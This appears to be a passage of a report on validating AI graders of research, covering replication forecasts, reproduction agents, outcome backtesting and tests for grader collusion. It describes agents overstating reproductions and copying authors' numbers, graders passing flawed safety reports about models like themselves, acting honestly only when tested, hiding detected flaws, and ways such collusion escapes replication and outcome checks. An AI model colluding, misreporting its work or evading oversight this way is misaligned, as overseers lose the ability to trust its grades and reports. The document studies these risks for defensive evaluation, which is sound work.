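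SCORE tested two methods on a larger set of papers, a market and a procedure called repliCATS, in which small groups discuss each claim before forecasting. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The market was typically right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. (The programme's press release gives 76% and 78%, but those are the best of several ways of turning people's answers into forecasts.)

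Machines have done worse. Rajtmajer and colleagues built three systems for SCORE, and *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026) reports that none of them could tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't, even though an earlier set of models described by Lee had been right 65% to 78% of the time.

The Center for Open Science then ran an open competition in three rounds. A team had to beat a Brier score of 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 50% gets:

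| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points (78% and 33%) |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points (61% and 29%) |

The forecasts improved a lot after the first round, when teams received its results to train on. But the third round used health research instead of SCORE's claims, and many forecasts there were overconfident. The gap figures also make the forecasts look somewhat better than they were, because they use each team's best set of predictions, picked after the outcomes were known. The organisers had said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be useful in practice, and in the last round nearly half the teams didn't score below 0.25.

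By this measure, a grader with the 35-point gap in the worked example would do about as well as the better automated forecasts, though the comparison is loose because the groups of studies differ.

Forecasts can't replace the replications, however, because the same clues, such as a confident abstract, may mislead both the forecaster and the grader.

### AI agents that repeat experiments

AI agents may make the replications cheaper. They are already very good at the simplest kind, which is rerunning the code released with a paper. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can do this and answer questions about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version of the test, the top agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. The software around the model made a large difference, with GPT-5.4 scoring about 44 points higher in one agent program than in another.

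These scores are too optimistic for ordinary papers. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that CORE-Bench took its papers from Code Ocean, a platform for sharing research code, which favours projects that already run.

Agents do much worse when they have to rebuild part of the work. PaperBench, a 2025 test, withheld the authors' code for 20 machine-learning papers and had agents write everything from scratch. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, measured how much the missing files matter. They chose one result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and gave four agents whatever the authors had released:

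| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code (public data only) | 15% |

Each attempt cost about $12 on average, so 40 would cost around $500, although the chosen experiments were fairly small. To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini, which would probably have done better.

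Stronger models still fail to reproduce most results outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 published results in fields from antenna design to chemistry, using each field's specialist software. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 59% of the available marks on average, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the results (14%). For 71 of the results, no agent achieved a full reproduction. In *PRBench* (2026), a similar test on 30 physics papers from March, the best agent scored 34% and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

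These scores may rise quickly, since few models have been trained to replicate papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 27 billion parameters to do this, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new replication tasks.

For now, an agent's failure to repeat a study is only weak evidence against the study. Experts had already produced working versions of all 93 experiments in Wu and colleagues' test, so the agents were at fault when they failed. Suppose an agent fully reproduces 14% of true claims and 1% of false ones, and a lab thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true. A success would raise that chance to about 95%, while a failure would lower it only to 57%.

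Those successes need checking, too. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but an AI auditor that traced each number back to the run that produced it confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine runs, the agent had copied a number from the authors' files. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by deleting each agent's outputs, rerunning its code in a clean copy of the system without internet access, and grading only what the rerun produced.

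Agreement with the published conclusion is a weaker test. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), an AI system reanalysed the data from 180 studies and produced no usable estimate for 11 of them. In the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time but came close to the original effect size only 24% of the time. On studies that people had also reanalysed, the system agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the people 83%. The system may be the better analyst, but it may also be biased towards the claim it was given, which would produce the same high agreement and make it a poor check on a grader.

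### When two replications disagree

Cheap agents also produce many conflicting results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers, but separate teams got conflicting results on 242.

AI judgments might help settle some of these conflicts. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) looked at three language processing studies in which people had rated texts by different computer systems. Two other teams had repeated each study. In every case only one team's ratings matched the original, and nobody could tell which team was right.

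Huidrom and Belz had groups of three or four AI models rate the same texts, with instructions as close as possible to those given to people. The models' ratings generally agreed with those of the original study and the team that matched it. For one study, on summaries of meetings, the ratings from nine groups of models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with the original ratings and −0.15 to 0.06 with those of the team that disagreed. Because the latter correlations were so close to zero, Huidrom and Belz suspected that this team's scores had been scrambled, perhaps by a coding error. In another study, the correlations were negative on two of the three qualities rated, as if someone had reversed the scale.

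The method is promising for finding mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than those correlations suggest. The meeting study compared only seven sets of summaries, one of which, written by people, scored far above the rest. Without that set, the correlations between the models' ratings and the original ones drop to between about 0.2 and 0.6. So the models mostly recognised that the human summaries were best, which is much easier than ranking the other six. Another of the three studies compared only three systems. In every case, the original study and one repeat already agreed, so the models' ratings added to an existing two-to-one majority.

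A lab that uses replications to check a grader can't let that grader, or any model likely to share its mistakes, settle disputes over the results. It could use unrelated models to decide which replication to examine first, then have a person compare the two teams' code and logs.

### A finding can replicate and still be wrong

Hullman (2026) raises a more basic objection to this whole approach in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, arguing that people who build AI reviewers treat replicability and other signs of rigour as if they were scientific quality. Hullman objects to using replicability to decide which research is more valuable, but not to checking that a report's citations are real or that its code produces its numbers. A report that fails such a check isn't what it appears to be.

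A real effect can fail to replicate because the experiment is too small or too noisy, or because the report overstates the effect. For example, a method that improves models on one kind of problem will fail a test on all kinds.

False claims can also replicate. Suppose a new method beats an old one because the researchers tuned the new one carefully and left the old one on poor settings. Anyone who repeats the comparison as described will get the same result. Leaked test questions have a similar effect, since a model trained on the answers will do well every time.

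Hullman adds that if reviewers reward replicability, researchers will put more effort into findings that are likely to replicate, and less into theory or into working out what to measure. A new idea can also look worse than its rivals at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system was initially less accurate than the Earth-centred one it later replaced.

A lab can use replication to check a grader without treating replication as a measure of quality. If the grade is supposed to predict whether a result will replicate, repeating the study tests that prediction directly. The 35-point gap in the worked example is evidence of how well the grades predict replication, but it doesn't show whether the highly graded studies were important.

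Hullman's own remedy is to write down what a signal is evidence of, which decision it will affect, and when it could mislead. For the report on deception, a lab might write:

- **Claim:** the training method makes models less deceptive.
- **Signal:** a second team, using newly trained models, finds at least half the reported improvement.
- **Decision:** whether the grader's passes can count as evidence for relaxing a safeguard.
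- **Assumption:** the test used in the study measures deception.
- **Main way it could mislead:** the method teaches models to recognise the test.

Writing this down helps the lab decide what to do next. Repeating the study with the same test can't show whether the method taught models to recognise that test, so the lab should also have someone build a different test of deception, which would be more useful here than another exact repeat.

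The usefulness of a replication also depends on the question. In an example based on psychology studies, Hullman calculated how much a replication result would improve a reviewer's decisions. The result helped the reviewer judge whether an effect was strong compared with the noise, but not whether the reported effect was in the right direction.

These answers don't address the effect on incentives. A lab that trains author models to produce reports that replicate should expect more reports with safe, narrow claims. The lab would reduce this pressure if it used replication as an occasional check on the grader and not as a reward for author models.

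### What replication can reveal about collusion

If a colluding grader passes a report with a false conclusion, independent replicators can expose it without knowing anything about the grader's motives. To see how clearly, take the honest and colluding graders from the running example. Suppose that sound reports make true claims and flawed ones make false claims, which again replicate 80% and 10% of the time. The passed reports would then replicate at these rates:

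| | Honest grader | Colluding grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive reports | 63% | 36% |
| Other reports | 63% | 65% |

Repeating the studies mostly confirms the colluding grader's passes, except on sensitive reports. But a lab would need many replications to be confident of this. If it repeated 20 studies from sensitive reports and 20 from others, the margin of error on the 29-point difference would be about 30 points. Repeating the studies in all 48 sensitive reports that the grader passed, and in 48 others, would reduce the margin to about 19 points, but the difference still would not prove collusion.

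Replication would miss some collusion. A grader could pass a study with a misleading design, such as a safety test that models have learned to recognise. Careful replicators would follow the same design, get the same reassuring result and count the grade as correct.

A grader could also do harm by rejecting good ideas. It might, for example, give low marks to every proposal for a stricter test of models like itself. If the lab drops those proposals, there are no studies to repeat. The lab would have to carry out a random sample of the rejected proposals to find out whether any were good.

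If the replicator is an AI agent, it may be colluding too. It could copy the reported result, but rerunning its code in a clean system would often catch that. It would be harder to catch an agent that chose its methods to get the answer it wanted. Hullman cites an experiment in which AI analysts told to support a hypothesis searched aggressively for an analysis that did. An agent could do the same without being told, and a rerun wouldn't catch it because the code would really produce the false result.

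To make this harder, the lab can fix the analysis in advance and withhold the reported result, so that the agent doesn't know which answer would help the grader. A colluding agent might still guess which answer that is from the subject of the report. It could also deliberately fail to reproduce an inconvenient study. One more failure would attract little attention, because even GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 14% of the results in Wu and colleagues' test. For the few sensitive reports that matter most, the lab therefore needs people to run the replication, or at least to choose the settings and watch the runs.

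## Compare grades with later outcomes

A replication shows whether a finding holds up when someone deliberately repeats the study. Other evidence accumulates without the lab arranging it, as journals accept papers, researchers cite them, and engineers try out the methods. A lab that has stored the model's grades can compare them with these outcomes, which take little effort to collect but are slow to arrive.

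| Outcome | Rough delay | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at a conference | Months | Which reviewers the paper gets |
| Rank of the journal that publishes it | Up to two years | Where the authors submit it, their reputation, the topic |
| Citations | Three to five years | The field's habits, the authors' fame, publicity |
| Retraction | Often years, if it comes at all | Whether anyone checks the work, and whether the journal acts |
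| Adoption by others | Months to years | Free code, ease of use, a famous backer |
| Success in deployment | Months to years after adoption | Other changes at the same time, and whether anything puts the method to the test |

Even conference acceptance, the fastest of these outcomes, depends heavily on luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), rerunning the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

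### Journal rank and national assessments

QED Science (2026), a company whose AI tool reviews life-science papers, scored 57,455 preprints (papers posted before peer review) for originality and validity. It removed the authors' names and institutions first, then published a list of the top 574. The company's white paper compares the scores with journal rank in three tests, which Booeshaghi (2026), in *Does your paper really suck?*, describes and criticises:

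1. Experts had labelled 975 published papers as limited, satisfactory or strong. At separating limited papers from the rest, QED scored 0.863 and journal rank 0.804, where 0.5 is guessing. At separating strong papers from the rest, they scored 0.782 and 0.774.
2. QED's scores for 2,879 preprints had a correlation of 0.63 with the rank of the journals that later published them. Within single fields, this ranged from 0.39 in systems biology to 0.78 in genetics.
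3. The company picked the 100 pairs of papers on which its score and journal rank disagreed most, and asked 15 experts which paper in each pair was better. It reported the 70 pairs on which the experts were confident.

QED Science says that experts sided with its score in 75% of "decisive" cases, but Spichak (2026), in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, gives the figure as just over 64%. Both would be right if, for example, experts backed QED in 45 of the 70 pairs, journal rank in 15, and neither in 10, because 45 is 75% of the 60 pairs where experts chose a side and just over 64% of all 70. Experts would then have clearly backed the score in only 45 of the original 100 pairs. The pairs were also extreme cases, so the result may not apply to ordinary disagreements.

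The second test can show that QED's scores pick up something real, even if journal rank is a noisy measure of quality, but it can't show that the scores are better than journal rank. Booeshaghi goes too far in arguing that the test can't succeed because disagreements count against QED if journal rank is a good measure of quality, and agreement proves nothing if it is a poor one. The company also treats the fact that 12.9% of papers with high QED scores ended up in lower-ranked journals as evidence against journal rank, but this assumes that the scores were right.

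QED's scores and journal rank could also agree because they share a bias. In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman counted the institutions on the company's list and found Harvard, Stanford and MIT near the top, much as in an ordinary prestige ranking. QED's co-founder Oded Rechavi replied that well-funded institutions do better science. Journal rank can't show whether he is right, because journals may favour the same institutions.

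*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) compared ChatGPT 4o's scores with expert judgments instead. In the UK's 2021 research assessment, two experts scored each article for originality, significance and rigour, and about £14 billion of funding depended on the results. The organisers destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Thelwall used the average score of the department that submitted each article. He gave ChatGPT 4o only the title and abstract of each article and averaged its scores over five attempts.

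Across 107,212 articles, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the departmental averages, compared with 0.22 for early citations. This comparison probably favours ChatGPT, because its scores can benefit from differences between fields, while the citation measure judges each article against others in its own field. Within fields, which is a fairer test, ChatGPT beat early citations in 26 of 34 fields and later citations in 21. Using departmental averages instead of scores for individual articles also lowers every correlation, because an excellent article from a mediocre department gets a mediocre reference score.

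A correlation based on average scores for groups of papers can make a grader look more accurate than it is on a single paper. *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT More meaningful than Impact Factors* averaged ChatGPT's scores for 130,000 articles in 1,300 journals and compared the averages with national rankings of those journals. The median correlation within a field was 0.64. But each average covered about 100 articles, so most of the random error in the individual scores cancelled out.

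### Acceptance and citations

AI graders seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* used 100 ICLR papers chosen for talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave accepted papers a median rating two points higher than rejected ones. Human reviewers also rated the talks significantly higher than the posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the models did.

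That comparison favours the human reviewers. The conference used their ratings to make its decisions, so the ratings and decisions were bound to agree to some extent. Each human score was also an average of several reviews, which can capture finer differences than a model's single rating, which was usually 4, 6 or 8.

Human reviewers showed a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, compared its review scores with later citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Among 414 accepted papers, scores had a correlation of 0.05 (standard error 0.05) with citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewing had identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

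Part of the first result is a statistical effect. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation smaller. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with citations across all submissions, and the conference had simply accepted the top-scoring 23%, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.15, which is roughly the highest value consistent with the 2014 data. So reviewers' scores may have had a modest relationship with impact overall, even though they had almost none among the accepted papers.

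Later conferences gave different results. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human scores and citations for ICLR papers, and still 0.43 among accepted papers alone. AI graders' scores correlated less with citations, at 0.24 when they scored papers one at a time and 0.38 when they scored five together. The study also ranked five ways of using AI graders by their agreement with human scores, citations and acceptance decisions, and the three rankings all differed. A lab should therefore choose which outcome to compare grades with before it sees the results.

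### Grade old papers as if they were new

Citations take so long to accumulate that a lab will probably have replaced its grader before it can use them to check the grades. The lab can avoid this wait by backtesting. It chooses papers whose outcomes it already knows, hides those outcomes from the current grader, and asks the grader to judge the papers as of the date they appeared.

The paper itself may reveal the outcome, so the ICLR comparison removed the decision printed on each PDF and switched off web search. Hiding a study's conclusions takes more work. In *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent reconstructed what investigators knew before they reached a conclusion, and another checked that the text didn't give the conclusion away. People checked 60 of the 988 cases, and 92% of those met every requirement.

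A bigger problem is that the grader's training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on last year's internet may have learned which of the previous year's papers became famous. Thelwall couldn't rule this out, because the departmental averages were public before ChatGPT 4o existed. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't help, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

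Even a faint memory can make a grader look much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a contaminated forecast as an honest forecast that memory has pulled part of the way towards the true outcome. If it moves a share w of the distance, the Brier score falls by a share

w(2 − w)

Suppose a grader with no memory of the outcome would give a paper a 40% chance of becoming widely cited, and it does. The Brier score for that forecast is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. Memory improves the score most when the outcome was a surprise and the training data covered it well, so a backtest on famous papers that everyone had underrated would be especially misleading.

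Models can also remember papers that were attracting attention before anyone had cited them. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested how well 17 models remembered 549 computer science papers. Better-remembered papers went on to get slightly more citations, with a correlation of 0.15. For papers from 2024, most of which had almost no citations when the models' training ended, the correlation was 0.19. These correlations are weak, and none of the models was especially large, but the results suggest that removing citation counts from a prompt isn't enough.

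The usual test for memorised outcomes is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers came after the cut-off, so no model could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably because models know more about the period close to their cut-off. A model with equal scores before and after the cut-off may also have memorised some outcomes.

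They propose two better tests. The first looks for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cut-off, because honest knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops. The second uses another model whose training ended before any of the outcomes:

| Brier score (lower is better) | Outcomes before the grader's cut-off | Outcomes after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
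| Older model | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The older model can't have memorized any of the outcomes, so its change of 0.02 reflects the passage of time. The remaining 0.04 of the grader's change is the estimated effect of memorization, and without it the grader would score about 0.19 on the earlier papers. This estimate is valid only if time affects both models equally. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimated effect of memorization will be too large.

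Memorised outcomes may be a small problem in practice. Zhang and Stadie found only one clear sign of them in current models, though they tested general forecasting questions. *PreScience* (2026) asked three models to predict what new scientific papers would contribute. The models' scores for the months just before and just after their training cut-offs were close, and one model did slightly better after. But the models may have memorised little about papers from the month before the cut-off, because people had hardly discussed those papers online by then.

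The safest method is to use only papers that appeared after the cut-off, as *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) did with over a million papers. The lab then has to wait for the outcomes, so the method works better for quick outcomes such as acceptance than for slow ones such as citations.

### Nobody learns what became of rejected work

Outcomes exist only for work that somebody pursued. The Scientist reports that QED's developers scored nearly 5,000 preprints to compare the scores with journal rank, but journals had published only about 3,000 of them. The comparison left out the rest because they had no journal rank, though they may have included both the worst papers and some that journals wrongly turned down. Cortes and Lawrence had the same problem with several hundred rejected papers that they couldn't trace.

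Using the grader to decide what to pursue makes this worse. In the running example, a lab that built only on the passes would eventually discover many of the 120 flawed reports among them. It would never discover the 40 sound reports among the 520 fails, so the grader's record would show false passes and no false fails. Each time the lab then made the grader stricter, it would seem to be improving the grader but would lose more good research.

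As with replications, the lab can fix this by also pursuing a random share of the rejected work. If it picks 5% of the 520 failed reports, it should expect about two of those 26 to be sound, with a 12% chance that none are. If two are sound, the true number among all 520 could be anywhere from about 5 to 130. Pursuing four batches of this size would narrow the margin of error to about five percentage points, but each report might take months to pursue.

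The people who pursue these reports shouldn't see the grades, and the lab has to limit which recommendations it follows. It can safely run a rejected experiment or develop a rejected method, but it shouldn't remove a safeguard because a rejected report recommends doing so.

### Good grades can produce good outcomes

A high grade can also cause the success it seems to predict. Scientists who see a preprint on QED's public list may read and cite it. If the listed papers have more citations than others in five years, some of the difference will be due to the list.

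Public reviews could have a similar effect. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so readers may have paid more attention to papers with high human scores, while nobody saw the AI graders' scores. That could explain part of why the human scores predicted citations better.

Authors can influence outcomes too. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML, another large AI conference, predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Of the 22 submissions that later had more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one author, while 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, according to Wharton's *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review*. Authors may know their work better than reviewers do, but they may also promote their favourites more, and citation counts can't distinguish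 between the two explanations.

Acceptance has become a less independent outcome as reviewers have started using AI. *PaperScorer* (2026), which describes a system that predicts acceptance, warns that some 2026 decisions reflect AI help as much as human judgment. A grader that agrees with those decisions may only be agreeing with another AI model.

Training a grader on outcomes can build these effects into its grades. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to predict long-term citations instead of copying reviewers. Its scores tracked later citations better than human reviewers' scores did. But a model trained this way learns to give high scores to whatever attracts citations, which includes fame and publicity as well as good research.

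The simplest way to stop grades from affecting later outcomes is to keep the grades secret until the outcomes arrive. If a lab needs to act on its grades sooner, it can circulate a random selection of its highly graded reports. Suppose it circulates 50 out of 100. If other teams use the circulated reports 12 times each on average and the others 8 times, publicity accounts for about four of the 12 uses. To test the grader, the lab can then compare use of the 50 uncirculated reports with use of poorly graded reports that it also didn't circulate.

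### Outcomes in safety research

In much of AI safety research, the most important outcome is that a disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a report concludes that a monitoring system would catch any model that tried to copy itself out of the lab. The grader passes the report, the lab installs the system, and a year goes by without an escape. That doesn't show whether the grade was right, because the system may work or no model may have tried to escape.

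A quiet year is therefore weak evidence. In the running example, a quarter of the reports that the grader passes are flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a model tries to escape, that a flawed system would always fail to stop it, and that the lab would notice the escape afterwards. After a quiet year, the chance that the report was flawed falls only from 25% to 23%. That chance would fall even less if the lab didn't notice every escape.

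Even a safeguard that often faces real attempts can be hard to judge by its record. If it has stopped all of 300 attempts, its failure rate could still be nearly 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a safeguard against a failure that must never happen.

The outcome can also come too late. A flaw in a method for training honest models might not show until models are much more capable, and by then the lab may have used the method on several generations.

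Labs can look at outcomes that are milder than disasters, which arrive earlier and happen more often, so they provide more data. For example, labs can record whether a method that worked on small models also worked on the next large one, how often testers got past a safeguard, or how often a later audit found a mistake in a report that the grader had passed. Anthropic learned from the first kind of check that its best method for training a stronger model with a weaker one didn't clearly help at full scale. But a grader that predicts these outcomes well may not predict how a safeguard would perform against a model that was really trying to defeat it.

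### What outcomes can reveal about collusion

Outcomes that the grader can't influence are strong evidence, because a colluding grader can't make a method work by praising it. In the running example, the colluding grader passed 48 sensitive reports, 30 of them flawed. If the lab acted on every report that passed, and half of the flawed ones visibly failed within a year, about 15 of the 48 sensitive reports would fail (31%), compared with 10% of the other reports that passed. With the honest grader, about 12% of each group would fail. Like a gap in replication rates, this difference wouldn't prove collusion, but the lab could find it without hiding a test from the grader.

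Many outcomes don't meet that condition. If AI systems help decide which papers a conference accepts, which work to cite or which tools to install, models that share the grader's aim could give a flawed report a good record. Those models would find it harder to fake whether a method works in practice, if people or independent instruments measure the result.

A grader that deliberately passed flawed reports only on rare occasions would also escape notice. If it passed one crucial flawed report and graded the other 999 honestly, the lab would see at most one extra failure among the dozens it expects anyway. The grader could also choose a report whose flaw does no harm until after the lab has stopped checking outcomes, such as a report on a test for hidden objectives that works on current models but fails on their successors. The grader's record would then look excellent while the lab was using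 it to decide how far to trust the grader.

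## Test for deliberate collusion and combine the checks

Any of the earlier checks might show that a grader passes far too many flawed reports about models like itself. The cause could be collusion, or a shared bias that leads the grader and the author model to make the same mistake. The same set of grades can fit both explanations, which differ in whether the grader passed the flawed reports intentionally or by mistake.

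A biased grader makes the same mistakes whether or not it is being tested, so a lab can measure them on test reports and correct for them elsewhere. But a colluding grader could grade accurately during a test, so its error rate there would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

### What would separate collusion from bias

Suppose a grader passes sensitive reports even when their experiments have no control group. Shared bias and collusion predict different patterns:

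| What the lab looks at | Shared bias | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Some help models like the grader, others hurt them | Nearly all help them |
| Subjects where errors appear | Any report with no control group | Only reports that affect how people treat such models |
| The same flaw in a report on ordinary software | The grader misses it there too | The grader catches it there |
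| Effect of telling the grader that its grade will count | None, or fewer errors because it takes more care | More errors on sensitive reports |

A grader whose results match the collusion column in the first three rows may still be honest. It could have learned from its training data that reassuring reports about AI are usually right, and so read them less critically than reports about software. Its errors would then favour AI models and appear only in sensitive reports, even though it didn't intend this. The test in the last row is more informative, because a learned habit has no obvious reason to get worse when the grade counts. But this test works only if the grader believes what the lab tells it about whether the grade counts.

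More direct evidence of intent would show what the grader believed when it gave the grade. For example, the grader might note in its private reasoning that a report has no control group, but pass the report without mentioning the problem in its review.

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates this activity into text. An AI investigator used the tool to search for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one pattern, the internal activity seemed to represent a caveat as important, but the model left it out of its answer. The equivalent in a grader would be a flaw that it detected but didn't report.

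Monitoring had already flagged the conversations as concerning, so the findings can't show how common the pattern is. The translations may also be wrong. The investigator was also a Claude model, so a lab that suspects Claude models of protecting one another needs a different investigator.

Collusion could also have a benign motive. Shankle's *Benchmarking Pro- and Antisocial Collusion in LLM Grading* (April 2025) proposed a benchmark, which had no results yet, that would ask a model to help train another model to write code with hidden security holes. If the other model wrote safe code instead, an honest failing grade would push it towards doing harm, so a well-meaning grader might pass it. Even a well-meaning grader would be unreliable if it misreported grades whenever it disliked their consequences.

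### How much models favour their own work

Most evidence of favouritism among AI models concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own work. This bias has many opportunities to occur. Liu and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3.6-27B to score research proposals from systems that ran on the same model.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The study measured self-preference as

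average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The study compares each model's ranking of its own answer with the other models' rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes good answers. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doctors had not finished their review, so the study can't show whether a model or the others ranked its answer more accurately.

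The size of self-preference is hard to compare between models. The other models already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so it could rank them at most about one place higher. It ranked them 0.97 places higher, which is only the fourth-largest bias by this measure but close to the largest it could have shown.

A model can favour its own work without recognising it. When Ansari and colleagues showed the authors' names on 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. They think the models were responding to features such as style and ways of reasoning. If a model's standard for a good answer is that it lists every exception, the model will write answers like that and also rank them highly.

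Models also favour answers from other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models in 9,312 comparisons, in which no model judged its own answers. Simply checking whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than it supports others mismeasures this bias, because it ignores differences in answer quality. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had almost none, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, which inflated Qwen's figure and hid Yi's bias.

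Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much different judges supported the same family's answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other judges, a bias of 7.6 points. The bias was also 7.6 points for Qwen, and 3.4 and 8.4 points for the other two families. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Each word or word fragment in a relative's answer was about twice as predictable to judges as in an unrelated model's, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

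Some apparent self-preference is only confusion, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions it had got wrong, Llama 4 Scout gave its own answer a 35% chance of being the better one, on average, and gave other models' wrong answers about 29%. Only 6.5 points of the original figure therefore reflected a preference for its own work. Qwen 2.5 7B preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

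Confusion could also explain part of Ansari and colleagues' results for the two Qwen models. The other judges ranked those models' answers near the bottom, so a Qwen judge that ranked answers at random would move its own answers towards the middle and appear to favour them. Confusion can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already ranked its answers near the middle, at 4.7 on average, and it ranked them at 1.7.

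Favouritism can also pass through training data, because developers often train new models on text written by existing ones. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself, by a model related to it by descent, or by a model in the same family. It describes this bias as harder to detect than other known biases. A lab that wants an independent grader therefore has to ask which models supplied the author model's training data, as well as which company made it.

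Anthropic tests whether Claude models are lenient towards work labelled as Claude's, which it calls a collusion risk. A Claude model grades records of an AI behaving unacceptably, for instance by misleading a user, and the prompt names the AI as either Claude or another leading model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded the same records 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt named Claude. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of an earlier system card, gives a bias of under 0.2 points for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and describes measurable favouritism in the older Haiku 4.5.

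An average of 0.1 points could mean 0.1 points on every record or a more serious 5 points on one record in 50. The test also changes only the label, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can push verdicts either way. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 favoured its own answers by 0.98 places without names and 0.88 with them. Comparing only those two conditions would have revealed no favouritism, because most of the bias was present without the names.

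None of this work shows intent. Familiar style, shared standards and shared mistakes could explain the results, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Mythos 5.1 was trying to protect other copies of Claude. A lab should therefore expect some favouritism from an honest grader, but it would have more reason to suspect one that favoured its own family by a few points in reports on ordinary software and by 50 points in sensitive reports.

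### What worked with teachers and reviewers

Schools have faced a similar problem, because either excellent teaching or cheating can make a class's test scores jump. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools, such as altering pupils' answer sheets. Their method combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its answers, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

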